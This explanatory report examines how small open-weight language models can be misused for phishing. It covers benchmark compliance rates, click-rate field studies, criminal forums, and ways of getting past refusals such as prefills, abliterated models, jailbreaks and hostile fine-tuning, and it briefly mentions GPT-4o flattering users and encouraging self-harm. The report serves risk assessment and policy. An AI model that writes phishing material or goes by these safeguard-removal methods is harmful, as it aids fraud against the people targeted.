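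The last four columns of the table give the share of requests for which the model produced something an attacker could use directly. The recognition figures cover only the five models that did the labelling.

| Model | Phishing recognised | Harmless requests flagged | Web | Email | SMS | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 26% | 2.5% | 4% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 6% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
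| DeepSeek-R1 8B | not tested | not tested | 13% | 26.5% | 37% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 7B | not tested | not tested | 53% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | not tested | not tested | 84% | 97.5% | 98% | 98.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 99% | 21% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99% | 6% | 68.5% | 85.5% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 5% | 35% | 45.5% | 48% | 75% |

The paper's main comparison is between detection rates of up to 96% and success rates of up to 98.5%, but the two figures come from different models. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B matched about 96% of the labels, which covered harmless requests as well as phishing. The 98.5% is Vicuna 13B's result on phone scripts, and nobody tested how well Vicuna recognises phishing. The gap is still wide within single models. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 96% of the phishing requests and produced usable emails for 79.5%.

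In the labelling test, the models received long instructions that defined phishing for each channel and required them to answer only 0 or 1, choosing phishing whenever they were unsure. In the generation test, they received only the request. If safety tuning included few phishing examples, or mostly blatant ones, a model can have all the information it needs to label the request and still start writing. Kwon found something similar under prefills, where models complied even though their activations still marked the request as harmful.

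A developer could close the gap by having the model label each request first and refuse whatever it flags. With Llama 3.1 8B, this would also refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Many of these were defensive questions, such as how to recognise a web address that imitates a well-known shop's. Instructing the model to assume the worst when unsure makes it appear better at recognising harmful requests, but the added false alarms make its label a poor basis for refusing.

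Llama 3.1 8B was by far the most resistant model on websites and emails. Mishra and colleagues suspect this reflects general caution rather than safety tuning aimed at phishing, but they report no generation test on harmless requests to check this. Its 4% result on emails applies only to the requests as written. When Struppek and colleagues asked repeatedly or supplied a prefill, the same model complied with most of their harmful requests.

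The researchers describe text messages as consistently the hardest channel for an attacker, but in their own results, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B complied more often for text messages than for any other channel.

Some of the study's other figures are also less certain than they look. The paper's main text doesn't explain who or what decided that an output was usable. It describes the labels behind the recognition figures as "initial" in one place and "final" in another. If they are the final labels, the study largely graded the models against their own majority vote. All eight models are older than Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

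Mishra and colleagues also trained small classifiers to screen requests before they reach the model. The best one correctly classified 98.3% of held-out requests from the same dataset. But GPT-4o mini wrote the requests for phishing websites, emails and text messages, while Grok wrote all the harmless ones, so a classifier could have scored well partly by telling the two models' styles apart.

Even if the classifier really were about that accurate, it would raise many false alarms where phishing requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are for phishing and the classifier is wrong 1.7% of the time on both phishing and harmless requests. It would catch about 98 of the 100 phishing requests but also flag about 1,700 harmless ones. A company might accept that if a flag only prompted a closer look.

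### Do the emails work on people?

Early experiments used hosted models and small groups. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) sent emails to 112 volunteers. Those written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 19–28% for generic phishing emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules.

A year later, the gap between AI and human writers seemed to have closed. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. An existing spam email, adapted until mail programs accepted it, got clicks from 12% of its group. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without help, and 56% for Claude's emails when a person could correct them first. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models'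 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), reports the same rates.

The equal scores don't mean that the model wrote as well as the experts. The model tailored each email to its recipient, which is called spear phishing, using a profile that another model had compiled from the web, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

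Heiding and Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters on the test with older volunteers. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, according to MediaPost. Heiding and Lermen sent one to three emails each to 108 people from two seniors' organisations in California, 268 emails in total. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link.

Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails from Meta's models, but 12 clicks are too few to rank the models, especially since each email had its own subject. The volunteers received no human-written or generic phishing for comparison, so the result shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people, but not that it is more deceptive than other phishing. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so they may have been more careful than usual.

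Czybik and colleagues ran the test most relevant to open-weight models, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They used only locally run models for the personalised emails, partly for privacy and partly because a real attacker might want to avoid a provider's logs. Software searched the web for each person's address. Llama 3.2 3B extracted the relevant facts, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model turned them into a profile, and a fine-tuned Phi-4 14B wrote the email.

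The study also included personalised emails by a senior security researcher, a generic email by a person and a generic email by GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by language models almost triples the click rate. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most generic emails went to people without any. A few hundred people with online information did get a generic email, which allows a closer comparison. These are clicks as a share of delivered emails, calculated from the published counts:

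| Email | All recipients | Only recipients with online information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, open-weight models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic, human | 4.1% | 4.9% |

On the closer comparison, the personalised emails did about 1.8 times as well as the two generic ones combined, which is still a bigger difference than chance would explain. (The paper's figure of 10.0% is a share of emails sent, not emails delivered.) Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since the generic emails were a password reset and a staff survey, while the personalised ones were mostly invitations to conferences, seminars and collaborations.

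The human writer spent five minutes on research and two on writing per person, and did more than twice as well as the models given the same kind of information. The models got clicks from about 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles, but only 6.3% of those with the longest ones. Czybik and colleagues found that when given more information, the models paraphrased and drifted off the subject, so fewer personal details reached the email.

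All the employees had received a warning about the training a week before the first emails, which probably lowered every click rate. The study also took place at one university. Comparing click rates across studies is risky because they vary so much with the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites an experiment that sent human-written fake emails to 7,225 undergraduates. The version with a threat about course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions.

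Some newer studies question people about phishing emails instead of counting clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace information the emails contained and asked people what they would do. The paper acknowledges that answers given in the study may not predict how people behave in their own inbox, where they are busy and nobody has asked them to judge anything.

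None of these studies measured clicks on emails written by a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The nearest evidence suggests that such a model would do worse than Phi-4 at personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues report that smaller open models often struggled to write well-structured, suitable messages, so they fine-tuned their models on examples from GPT-4o. Writing a generic notice is easier, and GPT-4o did no better at it than a person with an old template.

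### From a text to an operation

Besides writing the email, a phishing operation has to find targets, choose a believable sender, get the message past mail filters and collect what the victims type in. Small models help with some of these steps.

Reading web pages about a target is one such task. In tests on 100 addresses, Llama 3.2 3B extracted personal details nearly as well as larger models and took 18 minutes, compared with 84 for Phi-4 14B. Models much smaller than 3B often produced nothing meaningful. Choosing a sender from a list and returning the choice in a fixed format was harder for small models. Gemma 3 1B gave a valid answer 9% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 92%, and Phi-4 14B 100%.

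An attacker mainly saves labour. Processing 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost about $120, or three cents each. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes per person to do similar research and writing by hand. An attacker who sends everyone the same notice saves much less, because a person can write that one text in minutes.

Delivery depends mostly on things a language model can't supply, such as a web domain and a mail server that other servers trust. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, but they had the university put their server on the filter's list of approved senders, so the result is weak evidence that a stranger's mail would arrive. Heiding and colleagues found that mail programs blocked some ordinary spam because people had already reported its text or links. Newly generated wording wouldn't match reported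 text, but a known bad link would still identify the email.

Neither experiment collected passwords, so a click in these studies is only the start of a successful attack. The victim still has to type a password into a fake page, and the attacker has to be able to use it. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough.

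A small model can help build the fake page. Qwen 2.5 7B produced usable material for 64.5% of the website requests in GuardPhish, although someone would still have to host it. Research on building these pages is fairly new, and *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work looked only at the messages.

### What criminals are known to use

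Criminals discuss and sell tools based on open-weight models, but the public evidence that these tools have helped them much is weak. In the most systematic study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 closely. They later added threads up to July 2026.

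The forums had many advertisements for "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly altered or trained for crime, and many requests for free access, but very little about anyone using them successfully. People who said they had developed one widely reported product admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and said that anyone could get the same results or better from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

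Jailbreaks for hosted chatbots became harder to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within days. Forum users then began sharing jailbreaks for open models run offline, which keep working because the model doesn't change. But these models were generally slower, much less useful and demanding on hardware. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards on hosted models hold back unskilled criminals. They mostly saw adoption of ordinary commercial products, and the successful uses were mainly spam websites, social media bots and some kinds of romance fraud.

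Forum posts give a partial picture because successful fraudsters have good reason to keep their methods to themselves. The researchers say the archive offers little direct insight into professional groups that deceive companies or consumers. According to Heiding and Lermen, Reuters documented, for example, compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals hold abducted people and force them to use language models to scam victims. Heiding and Lermen don't identify the models.

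Cisco Talos researchers report in *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* (2025) that criminals are increasingly turning to models without refusals, including ones that anyone can download and run with Ollama. They show a phishing email from one of these, Llama 2 Uncensored, but they generated it themselves as a demonstration. When they tried to buy access to FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot advertised for writing scam pages and letters, the seller negotiated at length but had no working product. They also note that the better models need more computing power than many users have, so many criminals jailbreak legitimate services instead.

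Researchers at Cato Networks found two tools for sale that wrote phishing emails and malicious code, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. One was apparently xAI's hosted Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other used a model from Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, so it may have run on a downloaded copy. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports growing interest in local models and predicts that they will become the default for more advanced criminal groups, but the ransomware it gives as an example was a clumsy proof of concept.

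Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. The companies' reports are good evidence that the tools exist and that people want them, but much weaker evidence of how many victims there have been. None of the reports described here links a phishing campaign with real victims to a small open-weight model.

Phishing campaigns that use open-weight models could well exist without anyone having traced them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used language models in late 2025 to research targets and write phishing messages. When attackers run a downloaded model themselves, there are no company logs to search, and investigators can rarely tell from a phishing email whether a model wrote it, or which one.

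## What publishing the weights changes about misuse

Publishing a small model's weights probably adds little to what a phisher can already do, because fluent fake emails are easy to get elsewhere. The phisher mainly gains freedom from a provider's logs, filters and account bans. The concern is stronger for subjects such as biological weapons, where useful help is scarce, although small models also contain less information about them. Much of the debate about release therefore concerns marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow.

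### The argument for concern

The case against publishing a model's weights rests on four claims:

1. People can get past the refusals in published weights.
2. The developer can't patch, monitor or recall the copies.
3. The model gives criminals help they couldn't otherwise get at a similar cost.
4. Existing protections, such as mail filters, don't absorb the extra harm.

If all four claims are true, a release does irreversible harm. The claims about refusals and control hold for nearly every open-weight model, including many that nobody worries about. So whether a particular release does harm depends mostly on how much the model helps with misuse and how well existing protections work.

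### Getting past the refusals

Prefills, rewording and tampering all work against the safety tuning of small models, and most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it. In May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

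Better training is unlikely to change this soon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best tamper-resistant models withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders test them. An attacker may be able to run even thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars.

Hosted models can fail too, so the difference between them and downloaded models is one of degree. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can jailbreak hosted models and sometimes fine-tune them. FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards on two of the four leading hosted models they tried, but not the other two. A company can also fix a hosted model once it learns of a jailbreak, and the difference grows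 as hosted safeguards improve.

### Losing control of the copies

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

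Limiting who can download a model may not help much. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights quickly leaked. A developer can ask a site to take a model down, but people who already have it can still share it.

Some use of open-weight models can still be observed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies hosting open models know which models they run, so a developer could work with them on monitoring. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. These ideas suit models that need a data centre, but a model that runs on an ordinary laptop has no obvious chokepoint.

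Even finding the computer that ran the model may not identify the culprit. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' security controls, hundreds of them with guardrails removed. Criminals could take over such servers and use them for spam or phishing at someone else's expense.

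Monitoring also misses some misuse. A company may notice a customer who requests several hundred bank notices, but a single generic notice looks like ordinary work. More serious misuse happens on hosted models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026, opens by reporting that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

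### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people often disagree about open models because they are comparing them with different things. They propose six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
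5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the assessments incomplete. The spear phishing study, published by Hazell in 2023, considers low-skilled scammers who use a language model to write their emails. Hazell described the threat clearly but said little about how much harm spear phishing already does. The study also did not analyze how well mail services and operating systems stop such emails, or how open models might help scammers get around those protections. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that the study did not establish an increase in risk, not that the risk is small.

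The evidence on phishing is better now. Applied to a small open-weight model in 2026, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | Phishing text from a small open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster with a laptop who wants one notice for everyone, or personalised emails in bulk |
| Existing harm | Phishing is already common, and old templates, human writers and hosted chatbots all supply text |
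| Existing defences | Mail filters, blocked links, and a second proof of identity at login |
| Evidence of an addition | Emails from locally run 14-billion-parameter models got clicks in a field test, but no public report ties a small model to a campaign with real victims |
| Ease of defence | Defences that ignore the wording work as before; those that look for repeated text work less well |
| Uncertainty | Offline use leaves no company logs, and small models keep improving |

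How much a newly published small model adds to misuse depends on what it is compared with. It saves a phisher a good deal of work compared with having no language model. It saves little work compared with a hosted chatbot, but offers more privacy. If people have already downloaded open-weight models that write about equally well, one more adds almost nothing. This last comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish today, because the older models will remain available.

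That reasoning can miss a series of releases that gradually reaches a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 63% more capable than the model before the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk too.

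This process can improve generic phishing notices only a little, because existing small models already write them well enough. Personalised emails have more room for improvement, since those written by a human researcher did much better in the field test.

### Phishing text and specialist help

A model that writes phishing text gives a fraudster little help that is hard to get elsewhere. The fraudster can reuse an old bank notice, write a new one in minutes or ask a hosted chatbot for an email without saying it is for phishing. But someone trying to make a biological weapon lacks knowledge and practical skill that few people have, so a model that supplied either could make a real difference.

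In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the relevant biological information than the internet alone. They also noted that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle. Those results soon became outdated. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which in biology it defines as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could reach this level if progress continues at a similar pace.

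Volume makes the phishing case stronger than it looks from a single email. Dividing the cost per person in the university field test by the click rate gives the cost of each click. With the human researcher's seven minutes per person priced at an invented wage of $15 an hour, the comparison is:

```
models:  $0.03 / 0.104 ≈ $0.29 per click
human:   $1.75 / 0.242 ≈ $7.23 per click
```

The models' emails were worse, but each click cost about one twenty-fifth as much. These figures exclude the cost of web domains and mail servers, which both methods need. The emails also came from a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

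Most of this saving comes from language models in general, since a hosted model can also write thousands of emails cheaply. Open weights let someone do this unobserved, whereas the operator of a hosted service could spot a customer who submits 4,000 personal profiles. That matters most to someone running large campaigns over a long period, while a person who needs a single notice gains almost nothing from open weights.

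Small models' weaknesses seem to have limited their appeal on the crime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, but that disadvantage will probably shrink as the models improve.

### What existing protections absorb

Most defences against phishing, such as link blocking and two-factor authentication, don't depend on who wrote the email. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about the filters in mail services and operating systems.

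But if a filter stops a fixed share of messages, more get through when more are sent. If it catches 99% of a million phishing emails, 10,000 get through. If cheap text generation helps criminals send ten million, 100,000 get through. Filters may catch a larger share of bigger campaigns, which give them more examples to learn from, but a smaller share if every message is worded differently.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models can run on a phone, users easily remove the guardrails, and platforms struggle to stop the pictures spreading. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find. They made that judgement in 2024, and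 it may no longer hold because open models have improved a great deal since then.

### What release is good for

The properties that make open models useful to phishers also help legitimate users. A hospital can run a small model on patient records without sending the records to another company, and a phone app can work without an internet connection or a fee for each request. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed confidentiality among the main benefits of open models, along with wider participation in research and less concentrated markets.

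Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, legitimate users can also rely on keeping them. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026, whereas a business with its own copy of Gemma or Qwen can keep using it for as long as its hardware works. Permanent copies also help science, since Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

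Research on prefills depends heavily on open weights. Kwon could block attention to a prefill, and Qi and colleagues could compare a tuned model with its base version token by token, only because the weights were public. Some research also needs the training data, since without it outsiders can't tell how many phishing emails or refusals a model was trained on.

Security teams can use a model that doesn't refuse requests to test their staff or produce examples for training a filter, without giving an outside company details of their defences.

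Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of graphics-processor time, worth about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices. A start-up could download the models and adapt them at a small fraction of that cost. It would still need chips, however, and open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Open release also gives more people a say in what a model should refuse, which the developer would otherwise decide alone.

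These benefits don't settle whether to publish a particular model, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal-risk framework can't weigh them against harm. For small models, the benefits seem to outweigh the harm, because small models are best at private, local use and appear to add little to phishing.

### The dispute in 2026

The public debate over open weights is mostly about much larger models. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which urged US policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

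According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and has praised industry proposals to exempt less capable ones. Today's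 small models would presumably be exempt.

In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

Chinese releases also limit what any one country's rules can achieve. CBS News reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. A phisher can download China's Qwen as easily as America's Gemma, so a rule that affected only American developers would barely reduce the supply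 of capable small models.

### How developers decide

Developers have usually reported how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. For gpt-oss, they assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and measured what the model could then do.

Their imagined attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To play that role, they first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further on biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and separately on hacking exercises.

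Refusal rates can mislead. On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, but after the hostile training it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A refusal test would have given the released model a perfect score without showing how well it could answer after that training.

Dombrowski and colleagues' formula multiplies accuracy by compliance. A refusal test measures only the released model's compliance. In its study, OpenAI raised compliance to nearly 100% and then tried to raise accuracy too.

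The altered model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. Training on hacking barely helped, partly because the original model had never refused those exercises. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

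OpenAI gave hostile training only to its own model, gpt-oss, so it probably understated what other open models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. However, a real attacker might have better data or tools than OpenAI used. OpenAI was also judging a release that it wanted to make, though the non-profit SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests.

The study dealt with severe harms and did not cover phishing. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent phishing test for a small model. Such a test would involve fine-tuning the model to write personalised emails and comparing their click rates with those of emails from hosted models, existing open models and human writers.

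Few developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, several of which include small models:

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | none |
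| Releasing the model in stages | none |
| Tracing modified copies | none |

Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they write down. But some of these safeguards don't work well yet. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems. One is the lack of an agreed way to test models after tampering, though toolkits such as TamperBench are a start. Another is how to mark a model so that investigators can recognise its output or modified copies. Ordinary changes such as quantisation and fine-tuning can make existing marks undetectable.

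In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which would now count as a small model, in stages because it feared large-scale disinformation. It published four sizes between February and November, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found no evidence of misuse during that period. The delay gave the company time to look for problems, but OpenAI could not take back the weights of any size once it had published them.

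### The rules for small models

The main laws on advanced AI leave small models largely alone, because they single out models by the amount of computation used in training. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen3, that gives

```
6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations
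```

| Law | Threshold | The 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 17% of the threshold |
| California's SB 53, "frontier model" | 10^26 | 1.7% |
| New York's RAISE Act, "frontier model" | 10^26 | 1.7% |

To reach even the EU's threshold, the model would need to train on about 208 trillion tokens.

Above that threshold, the AI Act requires developers to test the model against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users.

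Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts developers who release their models under free and open-source licences from only the first two duties. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences should qualify. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because it requires companies with very large numbers of users to get separate permission.

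Some models are too small for even these duties to apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a text model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The 8-billion-parameter model is well over that threshold, but training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take only about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to also publish a safety framework. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and the same revenue threshold. Google may have duties under both laws for its largest models, but those duties don't extend to a small Gemma model.

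These state laws also mainly address harms much larger than phishing. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the three laws sets a minimum refusal rate for a small model or requires its developer to test it with prefills. A person who uses a small model for phishing still breaks ordinary fraud law.

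Training computation is an imperfect guide to what a small model can do, because distillation can pass on some of a much larger model's abilities with far less training. Wallace and colleagues think it possible that small models will reach dangerous levels of capability in biology. If they do, they could still be well below all three thresholds.
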